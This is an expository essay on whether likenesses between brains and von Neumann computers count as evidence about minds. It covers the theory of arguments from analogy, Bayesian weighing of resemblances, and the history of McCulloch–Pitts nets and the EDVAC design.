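# Resemblance between brains and computers as evidence about minds

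## Brains, von Neumann machines and the claims made by comparing them

People have compared the brain with the electronic computer since electronic computers were first built. Both receive and send signals, both keep some record of what has happened to them, and both carry many of their signals as electrical pulses. Scientists and philosophers have drawn much stronger conclusions from facts like these, including that thinking is a kind of calculation, that a machine could be conscious, and even that the world is a calculation running on somebody's computer.

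*The brain is a computer is a brain* (2021), a paper on the metaphor and its social effects, distinguishes two claims. Neuroscientists debate "the brain is a computer" as a guide to research. Technologists use "the computer is a brain" to explain their products, and the rest of us use it whenever we say a laptop is asleep. The first claim may lead someone to conclude that the brain runs a program, and the second that a computer could have a mind because the brain has one.

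Judging either conclusion requires a fairly exact idea of what brains and computers are. In these arguments, "computer" nearly always means a von Neumann machine.

### The von Neumann machine

A von Neumann machine is a computer that keeps instructions and data in one memory and carries out the instructions one after another in a separate processor. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, whose *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) divided such a machine into five parts. The arithmetic part adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, and the control part puts the operations in the right order. Together, these two parts make up the processor. The memory holds numbers and instructions. An input part brings material in from outside, and an output part sends the results out.

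The design is flexible because the program is stored in memory. On ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, technicians could take three weeks to set up a new problem by resetting switches and moving cables. In 1946 Arthur Burks, Herman Goldstine and von Neumann explained in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* that one memory could hold both instructions and ordinary numbers if the instructions were coded as numbers and the machine could tell the two apart.

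A von Neumann machine's memory is a row of numbered places, each holding one number. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) gave an example of an instruction coded as a number. 6809430217 could mean that the machine should add the number in place 6809 to the number in place 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The final 17 specifies the operation, and the other digits specify the places.

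The following program of four instructions, with its data, computes three times five on a machine that can add but cannot multiply.

| Place | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Add the number in place 21 to the number in place 22; leave the sum in 22 |
| 2 | Add the number in place 23 to the number in place 20; leave the sum in 20 |
| 3 | If place 20 does not hold 0, go back to place 1 |
| 4 | Stop |
| 20 | 3 |
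| 21 | 5 |
| 22 | 0 |
| 23 | −1 |

In Turing's code the contents of place 1 would read 0021002217, a number like any other.

The control starts at place 1 and fetches the instruction there. The 5 and the 0 travel from memory to the arithmetic part, which adds them, and the sum, 5, goes back to place 22. The control then moves to place 2, because it always goes from place n to place n + 1 unless an instruction sends it elsewhere. Here 3 and −1 make 2, which goes into place 20. At place 3 the control checks place 20, finds a 2, and returns to place 1. The second pass leaves 10 in place 22 and 1 in place 20, and the third leaves 15 and 0. When the control finds the 0 at place 3's test, it goes on to place 4, and the machine stops. It has carried out ten instructions, one at a time, and every number it used travelled from memory to the processor.

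The same circuits will do a different job if the first few places hold different numbers, because nothing in the wiring is specific to multiplication. A program can also do arithmetic on its own instructions, since they are numbers too. Burks and colleagues planned an instruction that would replace the place-number inside another instruction, so that one routine could work on data in many parts of the memory.

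### The nerve cell

A neuron, or nerve cell, takes in signals through branching fibres called dendrites, which lead to the cell body. A single output fibre, the axon, runs from the cell body and may be a fraction of a millimetre long or reach from the spine to the foot. A synapse is the point where the axon of one neuron comes close to a dendrite of another. The dendrites of one neuron take in signals from thousands of others, according to Noba, an open psychology textbook. Textbooks usually put the number of neurons in a human brain at 86 billion, but Alain Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that nobody can properly justify that figure and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion.

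Neurons signal with spikes, which are brief all-or-none electrical pulses that a nerve cell sends along its axon. At rest, the inside of the cell sits roughly 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) below the outside. When a spike from another cell arrives at a synapse, the end of that cell's axon releases a chemical, which crosses the narrow gap and acts on the receiving cell. At an excitatory synapse, the chemical opens channels that let positive ions in, and the voltage inside rises. At an inhibitory synapse, it makes the receiving cell less likely to fire. If the voltage reaches a threshold of about −55 millivolts, another set of channels opens near the start of the axon, ions rush in, and the voltage shoots up to about +40 (figures from the textbook chapter *The Nervous System*). The spike then travels down the axon to the next set of synapses, and the cell needs a short recovery before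 it can fire normally again.

A neuron's spikes stay at about 100 millivolts however strong the stimulus, according to DePaul University's *Key Concepts*. A stronger stimulus makes the cell fire more often. Nerves that carry information about light or pressure, for example, typically fire between 50 and 200 times a second, depending on the strength of the stimulus.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each excitatory spike raises the receiving cell's voltage by 8 millivolts and each inhibitory spike lowers it by 5. (Most real synapses have far smaller effects, so it takes many of them to matter.) One excitatory spike moves the cell from −70 to −62 millivolts, and the voltage drifts back within some milliseconds without the cell firing. Two excitatory spikes close together bring it to −54, just past the threshold, and it fires. If an inhibitory spike arrives at the same moment, the voltage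 reaches only −59 and the cell doesn't fire. The cell adds up these voltages without fetching an instruction, while billions of other cells do something similar.

### Digital, analogue and universal machines

A digital machine represents a number as a string of digits, each held in a component that has a few clearly distinct states, usually two. An analogue machine represents a number by a physical quantity that can vary smoothly, such as the strength of a current or the angle through which a disk has turned. A digital machine adds by following rules, such as the binary rule that 1 and 1 make 0 with 1 to carry. An analogue machine can add two currents by joining the wires that carry them. Digital machines can be more precise, because each extra decimal place makes a number ten times more precise. The best mechanical analogue machines of the 1950s were precise to about one part in a hundred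 thousand and did not improve beyond that.

Whether a system counts as digital or analogue depends partly on what the observer chooses to ignore. Turing pointed out that, strictly, no machine jumps from one state to another. Even a light switch passes through positions between on and off, but we ignore them because they rarely matter. Neurons are hard to classify because a spike either happens or does not, which looks digital, but the voltage in the dendrites and the rate of firing both vary smoothly.

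Universality, a property of digital machines that matters a great deal to arguments about minds, is the ability of one machine to compute whatever any digital computer can, given the right program and enough memory and time. Turing illustrated it with a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still. A lamp lights when the wheel is in one of its three positions. Six entries describe the wheel completely, giving the next position for each combination of current position and lever setting. A von Neumann machine that stores these entries, with a short program to look up the right one every second, will report the lamp on or off exactly when the real lamp would be.

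The trick works in principle for anything with a finite number of distinct states, including another computer, but nobody could write out the table for a computer. Turing estimated that the computer then working at Manchester had about 2 to the power 165,000 states. But one computer can imitate another without the table, by storing the other's instructions and working out, in order, what each one would have done.

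Universality therefore concerns the results a machine can produce. It does not guarantee that the machine will be as fast as the thing it imitates, or built in a similar way.

### Four claims in one phrase

"The brain is like a computer" can mean at least four things.

1. The architecture claim: the brain is built like a von Neumann machine.
2. The computation claim: the brain computes.
3. The reproduction claim: a computer could reproduce what the brain does.
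4. The sufficiency claim: running the right program is enough for having a mind.

The architecture claim is the most specific. If it is true, the brain has parts that function as a single memory and a separate processor, with instructions passing from one to the other in sequence. The neuron described above offers little support for this. The other three claims could still be true if the architecture claim is false, and old machines and human clerks provide examples.

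A machine can compute without a von Neumann architecture. Before electronic computers, engineers solved differential equations on a differential analyser, an analogue machine in which the angles of rotating disks stood for numbers. They set up a problem by coupling the disks in a pattern that copied the equation, and then all the disks turned at once. The machine had no stored program and no processor that took instructions in turn. A brain might compute in a similar way, or in a way that resembles neither kind of machine. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) defends a version of the computation claim, and such a defence need not rely on the architecture claim.

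Turing also used the differential analyser to answer the objection that the nervous system is continuous, so a machine with separate states cannot copy it. He agreed that the nervous system is continuous but argued that this would make no difference in a contest where the questioner sees only typed answers. A differential analyser asked for the value of π would type a slightly wrong answer. A digital computer could not predict exactly which one, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The questioner would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

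So a computer can reproduce a device built on quite different principles, in the sense of giving the right sort of answer to someone reading typed output. Reproducing the brain's exact output, millisecond by millisecond, is far more demanding. Reproducing a system's behaviour also doesn't show that the system computes. Forecasters' computers reproduce the path of a storm fairly well, and few people would conclude that the storm was computing.

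The sufficiency claim concerns the steps a system carries out, whatever its layout. When Turing wrote, "computer" could still mean a person who calculated by fixed rules on paper, and Turing explained the machine by comparing it to such a person. A clerk with a pencil could run the four-instruction program above and reach 15 by the same ten steps. If some much longer program is enough for a mind, then it is enough whether the steps are carried out by a von Neumann machine, a clerk, or a web of neurons with no central processor. This is part of the claim's appeal to philosophers who accept functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of.

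In a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson resisted the inference that a computer would have a mind if it could do everything a brain does. He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". If a machine wrote the sonnet and then defended its choice of every word under questioning, Jefferson could admit that it had reproduced everything a poet would write or say and still deny, without contradiction, that it felt anything.

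Turing thought few people would hold on to the argument from consciousness for long. Taken to its limit, it implies that the only way to be sure that anyone else thinks is to be that person, and most of us would sooner accept good answers as evidence. This is a strong reply about what evidence we can fairly demand, but it doesn't settle whether the right answers, or the program that produces them, are all there is to having a mind. Turing himself conceded that something about consciousness remained mysterious. To conclude that a computer has a mind because of what it has reproduced, one must also assume that nothing else matters to having a mind. People who agree about what a computer can reproduce still disagree about that assumption.

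The four claims need separate support. Yet arguments about minds and machines often begin with similarities of construction, such as the use of pulses or memory in both. Turing dismissed one of these similarities, the use of electricity, early on. In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage had planned a universal computer, the Analytical Engine, made entirely of mechanical parts, so electricity cannot be what gives a computer its powers. Turing called the fact that brains and modern computers both use it only "a very superficial similarity", and advised anyone looking for similarities to look for "mathematical analogies of function". The brain and the von Neumann machine are alike in many other ways, and it is difficult to decide how far these similarities support the claims that the brain computes, that a computer could do what the brain does, and that the right program is enough for a mind.

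## How an argument from analogy works and when it is strong

An argument from analogy starts from two things that we know to be alike in some respects and concludes that they are probably alike in another. Someone who lists what brains and computers have in common and concludes that the brain runs programs is arguing from analogy. Galileo argued this way in 1610, when he saw points of light on the dark part of the moon and concluded that the moon had mountains. Later observers saw lines on Mars that looked like canals, and some concluded that Mars had canals. Galileo was right and they were wrong, though both arguments had the same form, so something other than form must have made Galileo's argument better.

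### Source, target and Hesse's table

The source is the better-known thing that we reason from, and the target is the thing we reason about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form in three steps:

1. The source and the target are alike in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

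Both premises of an argument from analogy can be true and the conclusion false, so the premises give the conclusion at most some support. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse wrote such arguments out as a table with two columns, one for each thing being compared. A partial table for computers and brains looks something like this.

| | Computer (source) | Brain (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known likenesses | Takes in signals and sends signals out | Takes in signals and sends signals out |
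| | Keeps a record of past events | Keeps a record of past events |
| | Carries signals as electrical pulses | Carries signals as electrical pulses |
| Known differences | One processor carries out instructions in turn | Billions of cells act at once |
| | Engineers build it | It grows |
| Inferred likeness | Works by running a program | Works by running a program? |

The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an argument from analogy. The known likenesses between the source and the target are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. Features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target make up the neutral analogy, and the conclusion is always about one of these features.

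Hesse pointed out that we can read the table across a row to compare the two things, or down a column to ask how the features of one thing are related. For example, we can ask whether a computer's use of pulses has anything to do with its ability to run programs. People who compare brains with computers usually cite the rows.

### Why counting likenesses fails

The obvious rule is that more similarities make an argument from analogy stronger. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, and we know a good deal about both, the chance that they share any other property is 0.9. In 1956 Roy Harrod compared this to drawing balls from an urn, where we should expect most of the remaining balls to be white if most of those we have drawn are white.

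But nobody knows how to count properties. "Both use electricity" is one likeness, or three if we list the pulses, the changing voltages and the need for a supply of energy separately. Somebody with a case to make also picks the likenesses, whereas the balls are drawn from the urn at random. An advocate of the comparison who lists pulses and memory will get a very different fraction of shared properties from a critic who lists the facts that a brain is wet, grows and needs sleep.

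Even if we could count similarities fairly, we'd be counting ones that don't matter. The philosopher Peter Achinstein showed this in 1964 with swans and line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself; if one swan matches a second, the second matches the first; and if the second also matches a third, the first matches the third. The same holds for line segments and the relation "has the same length as", so there is a real positive analogy between swans and line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, and by the counting rule this gives at least a little support to the idea that line segments of the same length do too, although it obviously gives none.

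The strength of an argument from analogy depends partly on whether the likenesses it lists are relevant to its conclusion. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, receive its light, turn on an axis and obey gravity, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that living creatures inhabited them. Mill rejected this argument because we know so little about what else might matter to life. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, judged it less harshly because its conclusion claimed so little. In another passage, however, Reid thought it quite probable that the planets had inhabitants, while admitting that we know nothing about them.

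In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Both gave light of the same colour, moved fast and in crooked lines, and made a crack. Both travelled through metals, melted them, killed animals, set things on fire and smelled of sulphur. Pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid. Franklin didn't know whether it also attracted lightning, but he thought it probable because the two agreed in everything he could compare, and he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Pointed rods do attract lightning. In the summer of 1760, lightning struck one on a merchant's house in Philadelphia and melted its brass tip, but the house was otherwise unharmed.

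Franklin's list is better than Reid's because its items are things that electricity does, not because it is longer. If lightning were something else entirely, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to smell of sulphur, follow metal and melt it. Apart from sunlight, the items on Reid's list have no evident bearing on life, and a dead planet would have them too. Unlike Reid, Franklin could also test his conclusion.

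### Connections within the source

Hesse tried to define relevance. Her causal condition requires that the features in the source's column be causally related "in some acceptable scientific sense", and that we have no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation holds in the target. She also required that the target not lack any essential feature of the source. For example, physicists once had success treating heat as a fluid, but a fluid is conserved as it flows, and heat turned out not to be. Hesse thought the analogy was no longer acceptable once this was known.

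In a computer, electrical pulses fail the causal condition, since Babbage's mechanical design did without them and a telegraph line carries pulses without running any program. So the likeness that people often mention first lends almost no support to the conclusion. Memory meets the condition better, because a von Neumann machine needs somewhere to keep its program. But something can keep a record of the past without having a program, as a diary does.

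Hesse's condition looks too strict in some cases. Franklin knew of no causal link between his twelve likenesses and the attraction of points, and mathematicians argue by analogy about objects that have no causes. Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, therefore proposes a broader condition in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020). He requires a clearly stated connection within the source, which may be a cause, a proof, an explanation or a strong correlation, and no compelling reason to think that the same connection could not hold in the target.

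Bartha gives an example from geometry. If a rectangle's perimeter is 20 and one side is x, its area is x(10 − x). This is largest when x is 5, so the square has the greatest area. By analogy, the cube should have the greatest volume of all boxes whose edges add up to a fixed length. Bartha judges this analogy by whether the elements of the proof about rectangles have counterparts for boxes, not by how much a rectangle looks like a box. The proof uses formulas for perimeter and area, a fixed perimeter, and a theorem about where a function reaches its maximum. Boxes have counterparts of all these, so the conclusion, which is true, is plausible even before anyone has proved it.

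Bartha's general test is to list the critical features, those that the connection in the source depends on, and then check that the target has at least one of them and that none is known to be missing. For a von Neumann machine, the list doesn't include pulses, but it does include coded instructions and a part that fetches them. Nothing in the earlier account of the neuron corresponds to either.

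A defender can reply that a brain might run a program in some looser sense, without separate instructions or a part that fetches them. That may be so, but the old table no longer helps, and the defender needs a new account of what makes a computer count as running a program in that sense, along with a new list of critical features.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner reached a similar emphasis by studying how people use analogies. Gentner's structure-mapping theory holds that we match systems of relations and pay less attention to whether the objects look alike. For example, *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) compares the atmosphere to a bathtub, with water standing for carbon dioxide, the tap for emissions and the drain for removal. The water level falls only if more water leaves than enters, so we infer that carbon dioxide will fall only if removal exceeds emissions. We also know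 that bubble bath makes a bath more pleasant, but we infer nothing about the atmosphere from this because it has no link to the flows. Gentner's systematicity principle is that people favour large, connected systems of relations over isolated matches.

By this measure, a list such as "pulses, memory, signals in, signals out" is a poor analogy because its matches don't form a system. A better analogy would match something in the brain to the whole arrangement by which a computer's stored instructions determine what happens to its data.

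A connected system does not guarantee a good argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample about microbes, which biologists have found in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is also frozen, so it matches Antarctica more fully than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars was probably the better home for it. A fuller match can make the conclusion less likely if one of the matching features counts against it. Gentner (2025) also says in *Analogy* that analogical inferences are not guaranteed to be true and that we must check them against what we know about the target.

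Gentner also describes experiments suggesting that we shouldn't trust a comparison just because it comes to mind easily. In one, published in 2015, participants were asked to write a persuasive analogy for a situation that matched the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. So if the computer is the first thing we think of when we think about the brain, that may be due to little more than the fact that both use electricity.

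### Facts that carry the inference

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton (2021) doubts that any set of general conditions can determine whether an argument from analogy is strong. He points out that some famous failed analogies met the causal requirement. Sound waves and water waves depend causally on a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves must have one too, and called it the ether. The form of their argument was fine, but light does not need a medium.

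For Norton, an inference from one thing to another depends on a particular fact that covers both, which he calls the fact of analogy. Galileo noticed that bright points appeared ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight on the moon, then grew and joined it, just as the rising sun lights mountain peaks on Earth before the plains. The fact of analogy here is that straight rays of sunlight make the shadows in both places. A bright point ahead of the edge must therefore stand above the surface, and Galileo could calculate from the geometry that the highest peaks rose about four miles. Earth is only a convenient example, and Norton remarks that a head turning in a lantern-lit room would have served as well, since the tip of the nose is lit first.

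Norton has since explained in the same way why philosophers keep finding counterexamples to general patterns of inference. A pattern works only where the facts happen to suit the properties we put into it.

On this view, an argument from the computer to the brain needs a fact that covers both, something like "both hold coded instructions that determine what they do next". We would have to study the brain to establish that fact, and once we had, we would no longer need the comparison with a computer.

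Bartha thinks Norton's account suits Galileo's argument but leaves out many other respectable ones, because investigators are often still looking for the common fact. In the nineteenth century some physicists guessed that atoms give off light at particular frequencies the way a tuning fork gives off sound, in which case the frequencies should stand in whole-number ratios. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, and the comparison with sound was their reason for looking.

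### Worth investigating or probably true

The tuning-fork idea was sensible to test, even though it failed and quantum theory later explained the light in a completely different way. An argument from analogy can aim to show that an idea deserves investigation or that it is probably true, and much confusion about brains and computers comes from mixing up these two aims.

In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley used an analogy for the more modest aim of finding a hypothesis worth testing. There is no electrical force inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational force inside a hollow shell of uniform density. Since gravity weakens with the square of the distance, Priestley suggested that electrical force does too, though many other laws were compatible with what people knew. Darwin similarly described the analogy between breeders' selection and natural selection as part of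 what made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree" before he tested it against the facts.

When Bartha calls the conclusion of a good analogical argument plausible, he means that it is worth investigating, not that it is more likely than not. A rather loose comparison can make the idea that the brain runs programs plausible in this sense, because investigating it takes little effort. But the fact that an idea is worth investigating is not a reason to believe it. Researchers who keep a guiding analogy for too long may also start to produce data that fit it.

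### Likenesses as evidence, in numbers

To estimate how probable it is that two systems share a function, we need to consider how probable each likeness between them would be if they shared the function, and how probable it would be if they did not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

Suppose we begin 20% confident that brains and computers share some function. Then we learn that they share a feature, which two systems have a 90% chance of sharing if they share the function and an 80% chance if they don't. Imagine a thousand pairs of systems, of which 200 share the function. We would expect 180 of those 200 pairs to share the feature, along with 640 of the other 800. So 180 of the 820 pairs that share the feature, or about 22%, also share the function, and learning about the feature should raise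 our confidence only from 20% to about 22%.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simpler to apply using odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, here 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Three independent features of this kind raise the odds to 0.25 × 1.125³, which is about 0.356, or a probability of 26%.

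If a single feature has a probability of 0.6 when the function is shared and 0.05 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 12. Observing the feature raises the odds that the function is shared from 0.25 to 3, and the probability from 20% to 75%.

| What we learn | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, 0.9 against 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% |
| Three independent features, each 0.9 against 0.8 | 1.42 | 26% |
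| One feature, 0.6 against 0.05 | 12 | 75% |
| A feature of the first kind turns out to be missing | 0.5 | 11% |

It would take 21 independent weak features to provide as much evidence as the strong one. If the function is shared, the weak feature is more likely to be present than the strong one (0.9 against 0.6), but it counts for little because we would probably see it even if the function were not shared. The last row of the table shows that a difference can count for more than a likeness. Finding a feature that nearly everything has is weak evidence, but its absence halves the odds of a shared function, because absence has a probability of 0.1 if the function is shared and 0.2 if it is not.

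Even a small similarity can be strong evidence if few other things share it. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that people had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also work like morphine in other ways, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

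We already knew about the pulses and the memory when we started this calculation, so the 20% has to be our confidence with those likenesses left out, or we count them twice. For a new hypothesis, we may have no such figure. Some philosophers, including Wesley Salmon, therefore use analogy earlier, to help set the starting probability high enough for later evidence to matter.

We can also multiply likelihood ratios only if the features are independent, both when the function is shared and when it isn't. In each case, finding one feature must not change the probability of finding the others. Similarities between brains and computers often fail this test. For example, electrical pulses, changing voltages and a need for energy are close to being three descriptions of one fact. If three features always occur together and the first raises the probability of a shared function from 20% to 22%, the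 other two don't raise it further.

Dependence between features can also strengthen the argument. Suppose that the three features always occur together in systems that share the function but occur independently in systems that do not. The probability of finding all three is then 0.9 in the first group and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 in the second. The likelihood ratio is 1.76, and our belief rises to 31% instead of 26%. How much a new likeness adds therefore depends on the ones we have already counted. It may add nothing if the brain and the computer seem alike only because people describe the brain in words borrowed from computing.

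## How brains and computers came to be described in the same terms

Brain research and computer design have borrowed words and ideas from each other, and much of this borrowing dates from the 1940s. Engineers took "memory" from the word for a human ability, and psychologists later adopted "storage" and "retrieval" from engineering. This matters to the argument from resemblance because a resemblance is good evidence only if it would be unlikely between systems with different functions. If people created the resemblance themselves, or got it by leaving out the differences, we would expect to find it whether or not the functions were the same.

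### Older machines

People compared the body and the brain with machines long before computers existed. *The historical context of the computer metaphor of the brain* (Abrahams, 2018) starts with Hippocrates, whose theory of flowing bodily fluids resembled a water clock. The physician Galen thought that people were hydraulic automata, and in the seventeenth century René Descartes compared the body's organs with gears and pistons. After the telegraph spread in the nineteenth century, writers described the nerves as a telegraph network and the telegraph as the nervous system of the state. In the telephone version that followed, associations between memories were like the cables an operator uses to connect callers.

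Some of these comparisons helped. Matthew Cobb's *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* (2021) traces two centuries of scientific writing that compares nerves to wires, and the insights this brought. Nerves do carry electrical signals, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley borrowed mathematics that engineers had developed for cables when they explained the spike in 1952. But signals travel far more slowly in a nerve than in a telegraph wire, and the axon has to renew the spike along its length. Around 1850 Hermann von Helmholtz timed the signal in a frog's nerve at only a few tens of metres a second.

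### Nerve cells as logical switches

The comparison with computers began differently, because a mathematical theory of the brain came before the finished machine. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught logician of about twenty, published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. According to Piccinini's *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (2004), McCulloch had looked in the 1920s for atoms of thought, events so simple that each one either happened or did not. In 1929 it occurred to him that neural spikes might be these atoms, and that excitation and inhibition might perform logical operations on them.

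McCulloch wanted to explain reasoning and knowledge, and this affected how much biology he was willing to leave out. He and Pitts made five assumptions about nerve cells:

1. A neuron either fires or does not.
2. A neuron fires if a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active within a short period, whatever has happened to it before.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
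4. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing, whatever else arrives.
5. The wiring never changes.

McCulloch and Pitts admitted that their assumptions about inhibition and fixed wiring are false, but argued that for any net that breaks these two rules, another net keeps them and behaves the same way. Piccinini calls the fixed threshold a radical simplification too, since a neuron becomes harder to excite just after firing and synapses change with use. The assumption about delay matters most to the mathematics. It divides time into equal steps, with the events of one step affecting only the next, so that logic can replace the differential equations that biophysicists were then using.

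The invented neuron described earlier shows what the McCulloch–Pitts model leaves out. Three excitatory spikes and one inhibitory spike take it to −51 millivolts, past its threshold, so it fires. A McCulloch–Pitts neuron with the same inputs does not fire, because any inhibitory input prevents it.

Under these assumptions a neuron becomes a logic gate, a device whose output is a logical function of its inputs. Suppose every neuron needs two excitatory inputs at once to fire, and one neuron may form several synapses on another. Neuron C's behaviour then depends on how neurons A and B connect to it.

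| Connections to C | C fires if, one step earlier, |
|---|---|
| One excitatory synapse from A and one from B | A and B both fired |
| Two excitatory synapses from A and two from B | A or B fired, or both did |
| Two excitatory synapses from A and one inhibitory synapse from B | A fired and B did not |

Some functions need more than one neuron. Suppose we want a neuron to fire if exactly one of A and B fired. If A alone is enough to reach the threshold, and so is B, then A and B together will exceed it, and the neuron will fire when it shouldn't. No choice of threshold or connection strengths avoids this. McCulloch's later paper *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* states that a single threshold neuron can compute 14 of the 16 logical functions of two inputs. The exceptions are "exactly one of A and B" and its opposite, "A if and only if B".

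Three neurons, C, D and E, can detect whether exactly one of two other neurons, A and B, has fired. C receives two excitatory synapses from A and an inhibitory one from B, so it fires if A fired alone. D is wired the same way with A and B swapped. E receives two excitatory synapses from C and two from D. If A fires alone, C fires one step later and E a step after that. If A and B both fire, the inhibitory synapses keep C and D silent, so E is silent too.

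McCulloch and Pitts could join small nets in this way to build a net for any formula made from "and", "or" and "and not", with time delays. They could also write the formula for any net without loops. Nets with loops were much harder for them, and Piccinini finds that part of the paper almost impenetrable and in places mistaken.

McCulloch and Pitts asserted, without proof, that their nets could compute anything a Turing machine can if they were given a tape and the means to read and write on it, but not otherwise. (A Turing machine is the imaginary computer with an unlimited tape that Turing described in 1936.) Their paper nevertheless acquired a reputation for proving that the nets can match a Turing machine. The logician Stephen Kleene later showed that the nets on their own are equivalent to machines with a fixed, finite number of states, like Turing's wheel and lamp.

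McCulloch and Pitts also applied their theory to experience. A cold object that touches the skin very briefly can feel hot. They drew a net in which a cold receptor that fires once and stops excites a "heat sensation" neuron, while one that fires twice in a row excites a "cold sensation" neuron. They remarked that different nets could explain the same illusion, so theirs was only a possible mechanism. The same is true of any net designed to fit a behaviour.

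McCulloch and Pitts's boldest step was to treat each spike as a proposition about the inputs that caused it, so that a net of firing neurons was already drawing inferences. Piccinini doubts that anyone would accept this step today in the form they gave it. A lock that opens only when two people turn their keys together satisfies the formula for "and", but it doesn't think that both keys have turned. The formula describes when an event happens, not whether it means anything, and McCulloch and Pitts assumed from the start that spikes have meaning.

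### Neurons in the design of the EDVAC

Neurologists largely ignored the 1943 paper, but it is the only publication von Neumann cited in the 1945 report on the EDVAC. He wrote there that the machine's input and output corresponded to the sensory and motor neurons of the human nervous system, and its arithmetic part, control and memory to the associative neurons between them. He called the parts of the machine "organs".

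Although von Neumann compared the computer to the brain, he mostly gave engineering reasons for its design. A vacuum tube, the electronic switch of the time, could react in about a millionth of a second. A multiplication could therefore take 1,000 to 1,500 successive steps and still finish in about a thousandth of a second, compared with ten seconds on a good desk calculator. Doing several steps at once would have needed more tubes, and von Neumann thought a machine with fewer tubes would be more reliable. So the machine worked in sequence, which was practical because tubes were fast. He noted in the same report that a neuron takes about a thousand times as long to react.

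Von Neumann used neurons as a way of drawing circuits. Real vacuum tubes would have raised questions of radio engineering too early, so for the preliminary discussion he replaced them with an idealised element that either sends a pulse or does not. Following McCulloch and Pitts, he said he was ignoring "the more complicated aspects of neuron functioning", including temporal summation (the adding up of inputs that arrive one after another), inhibition that only partly suppresses a cell, and the after-effects of earlier stimulation. He kept thresholds only as the fixed numbers 1, 2 and 3.

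Von Neumann's circuit for addition needs four of these elements to add two binary numbers one digit at a time, starting from the right. Three of them receive the same inputs: the current digit of each number and the carry from the step before. They have thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, so they fire if at least one, at least two or all three of the inputs are 1. The fourth gives the digit of the sum. It fires when the number of 1s is odd, which is when the threshold-1 element fires without the threshold-2 element, or when the threshold-3 element fires. The signal from the threshold-2 element also serves as the next carry.

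| Step | Digits | Carry in | Number of 1s | Digit of sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The digits of the sum, read from last to first, are 110, which is 6 in binary. An element can also store one binary digit if its output leads back to its own input, because one pulse then keeps it firing until another signal stops it. McCulloch had been thinking about closed loops of activity in the nervous system since his medical training.

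This arithmetic does not depend on the elements being nerve cells. Von Neumann pointed out that telegraph relays and vacuum tubes would also work, and Claude Shannon had already shown in a 1937 master's thesis that relay circuits correspond to logical formulas. Von Neumann also noted where the notation suited tubes but misdescribed nerves. A pulse in a wire travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a designer can neglect its travel time. In the nervous system, travel time can be longer than the delay at the synapse. He gave all the machine's elements the same delay, kept them in step with a central clock, and called the uniform delay a point of "essential divergence" from the nervous system.

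Some engineers did not find the biological terms helpful. In October 1945 Calvin Mooers and other members of a naval computer project visited von Neumann, who explained computer design to them in the symbols of McCulloch and Pitts. Mooers later recalled that the visitors weren't ready for this, because the language did not come from electronics.

### Computers, stores and memories

When "computer" was a job title, armies and observatories employed people, many of them women, to work through long calculations. The U.S. Army paid for ENIAC to take over the calculation of firing tables, and Babbage had wanted to spare scientists the same drudgery a century earlier. Abrahams argues that machines and brains have similar outputs because we invented the machines to make our own activities easier and more accurate.

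People and computers both do arithmetic because engineers chose that function for computers, which gives us no reason to expect that they share others. The comparison is also with a person following a list of rules with pencil and paper, which is an unusual way to use a brain. A clerk who carries a 1 writes it down, and we can't tell from the page what the neurons were doing. Piccinini suggests, however, that McCulloch and Pitts thought their nets could explain pencil-and-paper calculation directly, as though the clerk's written steps and the neurons' activity were the same sort of thing.

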